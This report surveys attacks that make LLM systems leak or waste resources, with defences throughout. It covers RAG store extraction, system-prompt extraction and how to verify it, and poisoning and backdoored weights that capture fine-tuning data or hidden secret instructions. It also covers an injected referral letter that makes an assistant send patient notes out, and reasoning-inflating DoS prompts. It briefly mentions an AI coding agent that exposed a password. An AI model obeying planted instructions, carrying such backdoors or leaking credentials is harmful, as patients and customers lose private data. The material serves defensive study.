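Researchers call the use of a retrieval store retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. When a temporary worker asks the hospital's assistant about the side effects of radiation therapy, the system does the following:

1. The web application checks the worker's login.
2. The software embeds the question and compares its vector with those of the stored passages.
3. It selects the closest few passages, say five.
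4. It joins the system prompt, the five passages and the question into one prompt.
5. The model writes an answer, and the software sends it to the worker.

This question could cause a leak even if the worker means no harm. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives the example of a medical assistant whose answer to such a question includes identifiable details from a confidential patient file.

The hospital should check permissions at step 2, so that the software searches only the files that this worker may open. The login check does not help, because the worker has a valid account. A check on the finished answer can miss a leak, because the model has already read the file and may describe it in words that the check does not recognise. Filtering the results after step 3 is better, but if the software drops four of the five closest passages, the worker gets an unusually thin answer and may guess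 that restricted files on the subject exist.

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, modelled a similar healthcare assistant as a tree of attack steps. In a simplified version, an attacker who wants health records first gains control of what enters the prompt, either as a malicious user or by intercepting traffic, and then injects instructions. Stronger logins make the first step harder, and prompt filters do the same for the second. Narrowing the data the assistant can reach limits the damage when both steps succeed. The tree is a structured estimate, not a test of a working assistant, but it shows why a permission check is useful even against attacks nobody has foreseen.

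### Copying a retrieval store

An attacker who wants the whole store sends many queries and collects the passages that appear in the answers. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes the usual query as having two parts. One steers the search towards one region of the store, and the other instructs the model to reproduce the passages the search returns. The first part is harder to design because the attacker cannot see the store and similar queries keep returning the same passages.

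*Pirates of the RAG* (2024) automated the process with an open-source language model that wrote new queries. *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for that second model. Its program takes a passage it has already obtained, alters the words until the meaning, as measured by the attacker's own embedding model, has moved away from text it has already used, and sends the result as the next query. The attacker knows nothing about the target's embedding model, its language model or the size of its store. Within a fixed number of queries, the program recovered up to 96.9% of a store, and it recovered half of a store with up to 6.77 times fewer queries than earlier methods.

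The same number of queries can extract a smaller share of a large store than of a small one, because each answer can contain only a few passages. If a system retrieves five passages per question, 2,500 questions can return at most 12,500 passages. That might be everything a small clinic has, but it is only an eighth of a store of 100,000. In *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026), an attack on stores that include images reached between 8.76% and 9.90% of one collection after 2,500 queries, but only 1.14% to 1.25% of a far larger one. The last 500 queries added between a fifth and a third as much as the first 500.

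*ALDEN* (2026) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which collect as many different passages as possible, from targeted attacks, in which the attacker knows the subject of the store and looks for particular kinds of passage. A worker curious about one neighbour, for example, needs only one passage.

### Questions that look ordinary

Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, compared six attacks on stores of medical questions and answers, Enron emails, Harry Potter text and Pokémon articles. Five of the attacks tell the model to reproduce the retrieved text. The sixth, IKEA, asks natural questions and chooses their topics based on earlier answers.

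The table shows how efficiently each attack explored the stores before and after the researchers added a similarity threshold, which discards passages whose vectors are not close enough to the query's. The score is the number of distinct passages retrieved as a percentage of all passages retrieved, including repeats. It does not measure how much of the store the attacker obtained.

| How the attack builds its queries | No defence | Similarity threshold |
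|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 20.3 | 11.2 |
| Random text written by a model | 11.7 | 6.0 |
| Tokens fitted to the vectors of random sentences | 56.9 | 28.7 |
| Tokens fitted to vectors far from passages already found (DGEA) | 60.9 | 24.0 |
| Text that continues or departs from passages already found (CopyBreak) | 26.5 | 22.4 |
| Ordinary questions (IKEA) | 24.5 | 31.3 |

The attacks that were most efficient without a defence lost the most when the researchers added the threshold. Their queries are strings of tokens that resemble no real question, so their similarity to the passages they retrieved was typically about 0.2, compared with about 0.4 for CopyBreak and IKEA. DGEA also works well only if it uses the same embedding model as the target. IKEA's score rose, probably because the threshold removed passages that would have counted against it, so the increase does not mean it obtained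 more text.

Qi and colleagues then tried a second defence, in which a language model reads each query and rejects any that seem intended to extract data. It stopped most of the attack queries but had no effect on IKEA, whose questions show no such intent. The trade-off is that IKEA gets paraphrases instead of exact copies. This makes it less useful for stealing a novel, but a paraphrased clinic letter still discloses the diagnosis.

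Raising the similarity threshold to 0.5 or above cut the success of nearly every attack to close to zero, but it also made the system miss many passages relevant to legitimate questions. A doctor who describes a symptom in everyday words might get no result.

### Testing for one document

Membership inference also works on retrieval stores. It can be far more reliable there than on training data, because a retrieved document appears in full in the model's context, while a single exposure during training barely changes a document's probability.

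The attacker asks questions that can be answered only from a particular document. Suppose the temporary worker has seen a neighbour's discharge letter and wants to know whether the addiction clinic also holds it. The worker asks the assistant ten yes-or-no questions about details in the letter, such as whether the patient had fainted on a ferry. Guessing would get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts, so ten correct answers are strong evidence that the assistant has access to the letter or another document with the same facts. A referral from the patient's own doctor could contain those facts too, so the worker would also need to ask about comparable letters that the clinic is known not to hold.

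A refusal can reveal whether a record exists. If the assistant replies that it may not discuss one patient but has no record of another, it has confirmed that the first is in its files. A permission check prevents this only if the assistant gives the same reply in both cases.

### System prompts

Every conversation begins with the system prompt, so an attacker does not have to find it first. Coşğun and colleagues cite several studies in which certain queries made models reveal their hidden instructions. Reconstructing the prompt from output probabilities, as Nazir and colleagues did, is much less effective.

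The attacker's harder task is to tell whether the text is genuine, because a model asked for its instructions may invent plausible ones. One check is to ask in several ways, each in a new conversation, and compare the answers. Suppose five answers all tell staff to ring extension 4417 about lost badges. If the model were making up a four-digit extension each time, the other four answers would match the first by chance about once in 10¹⁶ attempts. Agreement on "You are a helpful assistant" would prove nothing, because the model might write that sentence every time even if it weren't in its instructions.

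Even a specific detail in the recovered text may come from a habit the model learned or a phrase it memorised in training. An attacker with access to the same model without the hospital's instructions can check by asking it the same questions. If extension 4417 appears in those answers too, it did not come from the system prompt. The attacker can also test whether the assistant behaves as the recovered text says it should, for instance by asking about a subject the text forbids.

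A researcher who runs the system can skip these steps and compare the output with the true prompt. Qi and colleagues made a similar check for retrieval stores, counting a query as successful only if the answer was informative and the search had returned a passage the attacker wanted. An outside attacker cannot see what the search returned.

### What an assistant remembers

An assistant's memory often works like a small retrieval store. The software saves notes and retrieves those that resemble a later question. If the hospital kept notes on all its staff in one store without a permission filter, a worker's question could bring up a note that a certain doctor was waiting for her own test results. *Isolated but Exposed* reports that earlier attacks on such memories all relied on a malicious user sending crafted queries, as in attacks on document stores. Giving each user a separate memory prevents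 those queries from reaching other users' notes.

Keeping users' memories separate does not limit what accumulates about each user. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied data that 80 regular ChatGPT users had requested under the GDPR and donated. The data contained 2,050 memories from 65 of the users. ChatGPT can save a memory when a user asks it to, but it can also save details on its own that may be useful later. The researchers searched the users' messages for words such as "remember" and "save", and found explicit requests for only 84 memories, or 4%. ChatGPT had created the other 96% on its own, although the search may have missed requests worded differently.

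About 28% of the memories contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% contained data in the categories it protects most strictly, usually health. Of the users who had memories, 54% had at least one in these categories. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not save such sensitive details unless the user asks. About 52% of all memories described what a person felt, wanted or believed, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. These shares are approximate because Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the memories, and on a sample of 100 it agreed with human readers about personal data only 74% of the time.

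The memories were mostly accurate, with 84% directly grounded in what the user had written. That makes them more useful to a thief than the original chats, which ran to 22,971 messages. A member of the household who opens an unlocked account could learn in a minute what would take days to find in the chats. The 16% without a direct basis can also do harm by misleading a reader, who has no way to tell them from the rest.

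### Secrets that strangers used

These attacks all extract text through the model's answers. People can also obtain prompts directly, by breaking into a company that processes them or by working for one. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (HD Moore, 2026) describes an experiment that tested for this at the security company Dragos, where Moore is chief research officer.

Between July and November 2026, the researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained bait, which security researchers call a canary, made up of a unique web address and fake credentials, including keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service. No legitimate system had any reason to log in with these keys, so an attempt to use one meant that somebody had read the prompt it came from.

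Strangers used keys from prompts sent to at least three providers, none of which had known of a breach. In the largest case, described in KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, the thief took every request that the researchers sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos infers that the thief was copying requests as they arrived. In the other two cases, some stolen requests carried a setting called Zero Data Retention, under which a provider does not routinely store prompts after processing them. Moore wrote that a privacy setting doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

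Other disclosures happened without a break-in. On a marketplace where the cheapest seller gets the request, individual resellers switched on logging and read the prompts. KBY Technologies describes one person in France who took passwords from two prompts and entered them by hand. Researchers planted web addresses in prompts, and a Chinese AI laboratory that Dragos does not name fetched the addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked as private. Somebody posted one address in a workplace chat 24 days after the researchers had sent it.

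OpenRouter, the gateway whose default setting had let customers share caches, responded within days. According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it removed three providers, withdrew the Zero Data Retention label from 125 model listings, some of them as a precaution, and found no breach of its own systems. It did not name the three. It did link to notices from three affected companies, and ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* summarises what went wrong at each:

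- At Together, an AI coding agent exposed a password on GitHub, and someone used it to download stored samples of prompts.
- At Phala, an attacker took over a server that was processing requests.
- Novita had misconfigured its routing and sent some customers' requests on to another company, MiniMax.

According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax said its security software had extracted web addresses from forwarded requests and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax has switched this off where it has confirmed the problem.

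None of these failures involved extraction, inference or any property of a language model. They gave outsiders exact text, including credentials that worked within hours, whereas the answers that Zhang and colleagues reconstructed from encrypted traffic to GPT-4o only partly matched the originals. For anything sent to an outside provider, the ordinary security and honesty of every company that handles the prompt therefore seem to matter more at present than attacks on the model. This also applies to the retrieval store, because the hospital's software places patient files in the prompt. Someone who stole prompts from the provider would get whichever files the staff had asked about.

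Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* points out that the study does not show that all providers disclose conversations. The researchers also planted bait that thieves like to use, so they would not have detected a thief who only read medical questions, or a worker who copied a retrieval store through a series of ordinary questions. Dragos's study shows that plain disclosure happens, but it cannot show that extraction is rare. At a hospital that runs its own model on its own machines, an insider with an account may well be the greater risk.

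### Defences and their costs

Checking permissions at retrieval is the most dependable defence for a store, because no prompt can make the model reveal a file it never received. This protects less when permissions are broad, as most are. If every nurse in a hospital may open every file, an attacker with one nurse's password can extract them all. The hospital then needs narrower permissions or a daily limit on how many different files each account can reach.

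Separate stores apply the same idea to whole groups. One customer's question cannot retrieve another's documents if the software never searches them. The question also cannot affect how those documents rank, which removes some of the indirect clues that a shared store can give. But the operator must maintain more stores, and staff who search across departments need access to several.

Checks on the answer help less. Qi and colleagues told the model to summarise the retrieved passages instead of repeating them, which consistently reduced copying but left the facts in the summary. Coşğun and colleagues attacked systems that moderated both queries and answers, and their program outperformed competing attacks on four of five such systems, with recovery rates between 50.7% and 96.3%. Qi and colleagues also found that storing documents as short statements of fact let attackers extract more sensitive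 information per token, because it removed the filler text around the private details.

Differentially private retrieval adds random noise so that any given answer is nearly as likely whether or not the store contains any one document. For example, the software can divide the retrieved passages into groups, have the model propose the next token from each group, and add noise when it counts the proposals as votes. This suits a question about which side effects patients commonly report, since dozens of files support the same answer. A doctor cannot use it to look up one patient's dose, because that answer depends on a single file, whose influence the noise hides. The protection also weakens with each question, so the operator has to limit the number of questions or accept a weaker guarantee.

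As a defense for chatbot memory, Dash and colleagues trained open models to rewrite a user's message before it reaches the chatbot, keeping the question but removing what would tie a sensitive fact to the person. The rewriting prevented this link in over 94% of the rewritten messages. Users can also review and delete what ChatGPT has saved.

Customers can reduce their exposure to theft at a provider by sending less data, and to fewer companies. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, Moore recommends dealing directly with a major provider because a privacy setting binds only the first company to receive the request. He also suggests that customers use software that strips passwords and keys from prompts, and set up their own canaries. OpenRouter's users can restrict requests to listings that keep no data. Switching off the use of their data for training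 does not do this, since a provider may keep prompts without training on them. Running the model in-house keeps prompts away from all these companies. The cheapest complete machine Dragos lists for this costs $6,950, and it considers the effort worthwhile for most teams only for their most sensitive work.

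## How does tampering with a model or its data make it leak more?

A hospital that runs its own model still has to get the model, and often some of the training data, from an outside source. Someone who can alter either one can make the finished system leak more, without seeing the private data beforehand or having access to the hospital's computers.

### Making one record stand out

A membership attack relies on a model treating a record differently when that record was in its training data. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) planted data that increases the record's influence, which is the difference its presence makes to the trained model. Planting extra copies of the record would not work, because the model would memorise it whether or not the victim's own copy was in the data, and the attacker could not tell the two cases apart.

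Suppose a classifier labels each record by majority vote among the three most similar training records, and an attacker wants to know whether its training data includes a certain patient, whose correct label is "diabetic". The attacker plants three records in the data: a copy of her record with the right label, a copy with the wrong label, and a nearly identical record with the wrong label. A single query with her record then reveals whether she is in the data. If her real record is absent, the three planted ones decide the vote and the wrong label wins two to one. If it is present, it and the two exact copies decide the vote, and the right label wins two to one.

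The same approach works on neural networks, though the result is less clear-cut. Tramèr and colleagues planted mislabelled copies of photographs in the training data of image classifiers. With no copies planted, the classifiers' confidence in the right label for one photograph of a ship was at least 99.98%, whether or not the photograph was in the data. With 16 mislabelled copies, their confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% if the correctly labelled photograph was in the data and at most 2.4% if it was not.

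They used the same principle in three kinds of attack:

| Attack | What the attacker planted | Result without tampering | Result with tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference on photographs | 8 mislabelled copies of each target | TPR of 7% at an FPR of 0.1% | TPR of 59% |
| Inferring a person's gender from a model trained on demographic records | 16 mislabelled copies of each target | TPR of 1% at an FPR of 0.1% | TPR of 30% |
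| Guessing a six-digit secret from a small language model | 64 passages with a false ending, plus unusual text just before the secret | 9,018 guesses (median) | 230 guesses |

The gender result is relevant to the dispute over when attribute inference counts as a leak. Without tampering, the attack did worse than predicting gender from the person's other details, which needs no access to the model. With four or more planted copies, it did better. By the standard that Shokri and colleagues set in 2016, the tampering created a leak.

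The last row assumes a powerful attacker who could choose the text that came before the secret in the training data, for example by sending the victim a strange message just before they typed the secret. Planting passages alone cut the average number of guesses by a factor of only about 3.5.

Records that resemble many others are normally the hardest to attack, and tampering removes much of that protection. Among the 5% of photographs originally hardest to attack, four planted copies raised the TPR from 0.1% to 43%. Tampering hardly affected the 5% that were easiest to attack.

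Limiting how much any one example can contribute to the loss during training weakens the targeted attack. With a moderate limit, planting more than one copy made membership harder to infer at low false-positive rates, but an ordinary attack without planted data still worked. A far stricter limit reduced that attack's success almost to chance, but also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 91% to 87%.

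The moderate limit did not help against a dishonest partner. Two hospitals might train a model together using cryptography that hides each one's records from the other. Tramèr and colleagues simulated a partner that supplied half the data, all with the same label. This partner could identify half of the other side's records at a false-positive rate of 3%, compared with 24% for an honest partner. The cryptography does not prevent this, because the dishonest partner follows the procedure and only supplies bad data.

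### Sharpening an estimate of the whole dataset

Planted records can also reveal facts about a dataset as a whole. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to mark letters as urgent or routine, and a rival wants to know how many of the training letters mention infections caught on the wards. The rival plants 500 such letters, all labelled urgent. If the hospital has only 100 of its own, mostly labelled routine, the planted ones outweigh them and the classifier marks new letters about these infections as urgent. If it has 5,000, the classifier marks new ones as routine. The rival can tell from the label alone roughly how common such letters are.

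*Property Inference from Poisoning* (2021) reports attacks of this kind that were right more than 90% of the time when the attacker supplied 9–10% of the training data. They worked on census records and Enron emails, and even on a random feature unrelated to the classifier's task. The attack in *SNAP* (Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues, 2022) needed less planted data. On census records, it had a 34% higher success rate than the earlier attack and ran 56.5 times faster. Both papers tested attacks on classifiers, so the figures may not carry over to models that write text. Limiting the share of data any one contributor can supply would make these attacks harder.

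### Teaching a model to memorise secrets

A language model rarely memorises a number that it has processed only once or twice. In *Teach LLMs to Phish*, Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) trained models to memorise such numbers more readily by planting short, ordinary-looking texts that each ended in a made-up personal number, such as a bank account number. They then fine-tuned the models on Enron emails that contained the real target, a 12-digit number that appeared twice, and prompted them with the text that preceded it.

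Without planted text, the attack never recovered a secret. With 50 planted texts about unrelated subjects, the model with 2.8 billion weights produced all 12 digits of the secret about 10% of the time. When the attacker knew that the secret would follow a short biography and planted one of Alexander Hamilton, the American statesman, the rate rose to about 40%, and it reached 80% in the most favourable settings. Small changes to the prompt did not stop the model from producing the secret, so it seems to have learned a general tendency to memorise numbers that follow a certain kind of text.

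The habit can last a long time. When the researchers planted the texts a third of the way through pretraining and then trained the model on clean text for 10,000 steps, they still recovered about 30% of secrets. An attacker could therefore put such texts on a public website and wait for someone to fine-tune a model that had trained on them. The secrets themselves faded faster, and the recovery rate fell to zero after 1,000 further steps of clean training. Most of the experiments let the attacker query the model at every training step, which few real attackers could do.

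Removing duplicates from the training data does not stop the attack, because the attacker can word each planted text differently. Removing account and card numbers from the private data before fine-tuning is more reliable, because the model then cannot memorise them, whatever text the attacker plants.

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) reports higher rates with about 100 planted records per secret. Each record looks like the victim's but contains a random number. The attacker adds tokens chosen so that training on the record makes this wrong number less probable in the record's ordinary form, leaving the true number as the only probable answer. After 20 passes over the data, between 54% and 100% of the secrets, depending on the model, had a better than even chance of appearing in a single answer, compared with at most 1% without planted records. Planting 50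 records had little effect, and 500 worked less well than 100. In federated learning, one dishonest participant out of ten could expose the others' numbers at rates of 83% to 100%.

Al Mamun and colleagues' results do not support their claim that a version of their attack defeats differential privacy. A smaller value of the parameter ε means a stronger privacy guarantee. At an ε of 10, the strictest setting they tried, the true number scored below the average candidate. It ranked first only when the added noise was so small that ε was infinite, which provides no guarantee.

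### Weights that trap training data

Many firms start from a model that someone else has published. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed that the publisher can set weights that copy a customer's training examples into the model as it trains. Each trap is a small unit that computes

h = max(0, w·x + b)

where x is the list of numbers that represents an input, and w and b are weights that the publisher chose so that h is above zero for only a few inputs. When one of these inputs arrives, the training step changes the weights to

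w′ = w − c·x and b′ = b − c

where c is a large number. The publisher knows the original weights, so dividing the change in w by the change in b gives x. If x is (0.2, 0.9) and c is 50, w changes by 10 and 45 and b changes by 50, and the two ratios are 0.2 and 0.9. The same step pushes h far below zero for later inputs, so the trap closes and the rest of training does not overwrite what it holds.

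To capture a whole sentence, Feng and Tramèr built groups of traps that respond together, one for each position in the text. They put the traps into BERT, an older language model often used for sorting text, and fine-tuned it to sort questions by type. They then recovered several of the questions almost perfectly from the weights. The traps lowered the model's accuracy somewhat, though a publisher could offset this with a larger model. Feng and Tramèr tested these data-capturing traps only in classifiers whose fine-tuning adjusts every weight, and left LoRA for later work.

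A firm that keeps its fine-tuned weights private makes the traps harder to read, but not always impossible. Feng and Tramèr rebuilt a captured image from a small image classifier with fewer than 10,000 queries and no access to the weights, though they showed this only for simple models and not for BERT. A publisher who can only query the fine-tuned model can also set a trap for one particular record and learn with certainty whether the firm trained on it. When Feng and Tramèr tested this trap with differentially private training, the leak came close to the maximum the guarantee permits. They conclude that a loose guarantee is unsafe if the firm does not trust the model's publisher.

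Other researchers have tried simpler tampering. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *Privacy Backdoors*, altered published models so that membership inference on a customer's data worked much better. The survey *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2024) describes PreCurious, which prepares a model to overfit whatever private data a customer later trains it on. *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (2025) covers the case where someone combines the weights of several downloaded models and an attacker has trained one of them to output personal details on request.

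### Getting a customer's questions back from an open model

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on text-generating models that needs only their answers. Before publishing a model, the supplier trains it to respond to a secret instruction by repeating, word for word, a user question from its training data that begins with a given word. A firm then fine-tunes the model on its own questions and answers. This changes which questions the model has memorised, but the model still responds to the secret instruction in the same way, so the supplier can use it to get the firm's questions.

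The researchers tried this on four open models with 3 to 32 billion weights, using 5,000 private examples. The supplier recovered as many as 76.3% of the questions exactly without knowing anything about them, and 94.9% when given all their opening words. Some questions leaked even without tampering. In one comparison on a 7-billion-weight model, the same instruction recovered 9.1% of the questions from an untampered model and 39.6% from the tampered one. Tampering did not make the models worse at general tasks.

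The attack relies on the model learning to predict the questions as well as the answers, which is the default in some widely used fine-tuning software. If Zhang and colleagues are right about this, a firm could reduce the risk by training only on the answers. A firm that monitors its service might also notice the attack, because the supplier samples 2,000 answers for each likely opening word, which is about 100,000 requests for 50 opening words.

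Testing a downloaded model for a hidden instruction is unreliable. When Zhang and colleagues hid an ordinary English instruction, a similarly worded one also recovered far more questions from the tampered model than from a clean one (26.7% against 4.6%), a gap that would have exposed the tampering. When they hid a meaningless string instead, the same test recovered only 6.2%. Fine-tuning for longer did not remove the hidden response and could strengthen it.

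A firm therefore has to rely mostly on knowing where its model came from. It can confirm that nobody altered a file in transit by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the one its publisher lists, but this offers no protection if the publisher is the attacker. The check should also cover any code that comes with the weights, which *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) treats as another place to hide such an attack. Researchers built the tampered models in all these studies themselves, so the results do not indicate how common such models are.

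### Planted documents

Text planted in a retrieval store takes effect without any training. In the earlier referral letter example, if the model follows the letter's instruction when a doctor asks for a summary, it sends the notes to the letter's author, who never logged in. Permission checks do not prevent this, because the doctor is allowed to open every file involved.

The letter's author also needs a way to get the notes out, such as an email tool or a web address that the assistant will open. The hospital can remove these routes while the assistant is handling outside text, or require staff to approve each message. It can also record who supplied each document and keep outside letters in a separate store. This makes a letter less likely to enter a prompt alongside unrelated files, but does not help when the doctor's question is about the letter. If staff discover the letter, they can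 delete it, whereas a model with tampered weights may have to be replaced.

Attackers can make a model leak its prompt by planting text in its pretraining data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) describes models that learned from such text to repeat their prompt whenever it contained a trigger. In one example, a model that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant reproduced a 50-token prompt exactly.

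### Using a leak to tamper

Facts gained from a leak can make later tampering more effective. In experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, planted passages made a secret easier to guess only if the attacker knew more than about eight of the tokens just before it. An attacker who had extracted one of a hospital's standard letters would know the wording that precedes a patient number. The attack by Al Mamun and colleagues needed the format of the target records and a stand-in model of the same design as the victim's, so leaked details of a provider's model would help too. Attackers also gain from knowing that a secret follows a biography, or which words a firm's questions begin with.

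These comparisons are good evidence that such knowledge helps, but the researchers gave it to their simulated attackers. They did not extract a template from one system and use it to tamper with another. A recovered system prompt that lists an assistant's tools would presumably help someone write a planted instruction, but how much it would help is uncertain.

The evidence is stronger for leaked passwords. In the Dragos study, attackers tried to log in with keys they had found in stolen prompts. Anyone who gets into an account this way may be able to change its contents without poisoning anything. However, the attackers got the prompts through ordinary intrusions and dishonest resellers, not by querying a model. Following OWASP's advice to keep passwords out of prompts would prevent stolen prompts from exposing them.

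### False evidence

A model asked for someone's phone number may invent a plausible one that belongs to a stranger, who will get the calls if the attacker publishes it. If a model completes a letter about a named patient with an invented diagnosis, a reader cannot tell that it is false, and the patient can be harmed even though nothing has leaked. Panda and colleagues note that attackers can check card numbers against their built-in checksum. About one in ten random numbers still passes, and there is no similar check for a diagnosis.

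Researchers face the same problem when they count leaks. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) count every string that looks like an email address or phone number, and separately count those that also occur in the training data. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) reports that in the experiment by Nasr and colleagues, 85.8% of the outputs that contained personal details matched real training data. The rest may have been invented or come from pages missing from the comparison collection.

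A model can give a correct personal detail without having memorized it, for example by guessing an email address from a name and employer. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) distinguishes details that a model gives in response to a general request from those it gives only when the prompt includes the person's name or the text that came before the detail.

Attackers can also falsify the evidence that a model trained on a text. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a novelist who wants to sue a developer that never used her books. She publishes text that differs enough from her novel not to count as a copy but affects the model in much the same way. If the developer collects this text from the web, a membership test may wrongly indicate that the novel was in the training data. Conversely, replacing a single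 copy or near-copy of a text with a carefully altered one can make a test miss that text.

Mangaokar and colleagues tested this on fine-tuned models, using four definitions of a copy, and existing tests did much worse than guessing. They also proved a trade-off between a test's accuracy on clean data and its resistance to planted text. Unlike the novelist, their simulated attacker could see the training set and replace texts in it.

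Matched controls do not solve this problem, because the novelist's planted text raises the score of her novel but not those of the control novels, which makes the false claim look stronger. The random codes that Braun describes are harder to fake if the hospital keeps its choice of code secret. But a code shows only that some text containing it reached the training data. Someone who had seen the letters could have copied the code onto a public page, which the developer's software then collected. A developer who keeps the training data, with a dated record of each document's source, can search for that page and show how the code got in.

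## How do these attacks, and the responses to them, affect availability?

An attacker who extracts text or tests guesses uses the same servers as everyone else. The extra requests can slow those servers down, and the provider may respond by restricting the service for all its customers.

### The load of an extraction campaign

When Ahmed and colleagues recovered almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they sent 480 requests for more text and capped each reply at 250 tokens. The model therefore wrote at most 480 × 250 = 120,000 tokens. The input was much larger, because each request had to include everything the model had written so far. If every reply reached the cap, the total was

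250 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 479) = 28,740,000 tokens

or about 240 times the output. Ahmed and colleagues give long context as the reason such runs were so expensive ($119.97 for this one). The server may have done much less work than the bill suggests, since a prefix cache would let it skip text it had already processed.

The output was modest by the standards of ordinary use. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave short factual questions to Qwen3-32B, an open model that reasons in writing before it answers, and it wrote an average of 1,394 tokens per question. At that rate, 86 questions would produce as much text as the whole novel. The run's 480 requests were more unusual, as the chat histories that 80 ChatGPT users donated to Dash and colleagues held around 300 messages per person.

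Refusals can add to the load because attackers retry. Researchers made 5,179 attempts before GPT-4.1 began to output the book, then sent only 31 requests for more text. Untargeted extraction can also be wasteful. In one test, Nasr and colleagues generated 50 million tokens from ChatGPT, and only 0.02% were in passages copied from their comparison collection. Zhang and colleagues spent little on queries when they reconstructed encrypted chats, because most of the computation ran on their own computers.

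The largest load described in these sources came from people copying a model's abilities, not its training data. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so a typical account may not have looked unusually busy. Anthropic does not report that the campaigns slowed the service for other users.

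### Prompts that make a model run on

Other attackers try to waste computation. In 2021 Ilia Shumailov and others described "sponge" examples, inputs chosen to make a neural network use as much time and energy as possible. A language model stops writing when it produces a special end token, so an attacker can prolong its answers by making that token less likely. If the model had the same probability *q* of stopping at every step, its average answer would be 1/*q* tokens long. Lowering *q* from 1 in 300 to 1 in 30,000 would lengthen the average answer from 300 tokens to 30,000, unless the server cut it off first.

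*Chatter Attack* (2026) does this by adding text in front of an ordinary question. Its scenarios include a business rival who wants to raise a provider's costs and a dishonest reseller who alters customers' prompts before passing them on. Poisoning can have the same effect. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes an experiment in which poisoning less than 1% of the training data made a model write without end every time a trigger appeared, even after safety training.

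Models that reason before answering give attackers more to work with, because the length of the reasoning depends on the question. Liu and colleagues approximate the provider's cost for one request as

cost ≈ κ × (prompt tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

where κ is the cost per token. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays nothing extra for long reasoning, so the provider bears the cost. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkTrap*, also start from this pricing.

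Liu and colleagues trained a model to write short, natural-sounding puzzles that make other models reason for as long as possible. Measuring the length of the reasoning directly would have taken up to 191 seconds per puzzle, and longer as the puzzles improved, so they trained a small predictor to estimate it from a model's internal state in about 0.2 milliseconds. Across ten models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, puzzles averaging 60 tokens made the models generate an average of 17,096 tokens. With somewhat longer puzzles, the averages ranged from 2,689 tokens for Kimi-K2 to 30,924 for MiniMax-M2.

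Filters barely distinguished these puzzles from real work. A combined check on the prompt and the first 2,000 tokens of output flagged 1.6% of one set of attack puzzles and 1.1% of problems from a mathematics competition. The competition problems also used many tokens, at 12,662 each on the same model compared with 19,698 for the puzzles.

An attacker can also make somebody else's application send the queries. The survey describes OverThink, an attack that plants decoy reasoning problems in public content that an application reads. It increased the amount of reasoning by up to 46 times while the answers stayed correct, so the application's owner would notice only slower replies and a larger bill.

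Results for the same attack can differ widely between tests. The survey reports that the AutoDoS attack increased response times more than 250-fold. In Liu and colleagues' tests, AutoDoS prompts averaged 5,215 tokens and made the model write only about twice as much text. The team's prompt filter caught every AutoDoS prompt.

To estimate the effect on other users, Liu and colleagues simulated a server that handled requests one at a time, in order of arrival. When 10% of the requests were hostile and answers could run to 32,000 tokens, the hostile requests took up 64.3% of the computing time. The number of harmless questions the server answered fell from 8.52 a minute to 4.28. Capping answers at 4,000 tokens limited this drop to 28.5%, but a cap that low would cut off long answers that people need.

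### Endless output and leaked text

The ChatGPT attack by Nasr and colleagues both wasted computation and leaked data. It made the model repeat itself, usually several hundred times, until it started producing other text. Most of that text was nonsense, but a small part was memorised training data.

Engineers at Dropbox, which uses OpenAI's models in its products, found the same two problems. Breitenbach and Wood (2024), in *Bye Bye Bye*, describe prompts that still extracted memorised text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 after OpenAI began filtering the original kind. One GPT-3.5 answer matched more than 100 tokens of a software manual. Some requests to GPT-4 also ran until the connection timed out after ten minutes. An eight-token prompt produced more than 10,700 tokens in that time, about a third of the model's limit. In January 2024 OpenAI widened its filter and began stopping long-running requests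 on the server. It confirmed the extraction as a vulnerability but did not confirm the long requests as a bug.

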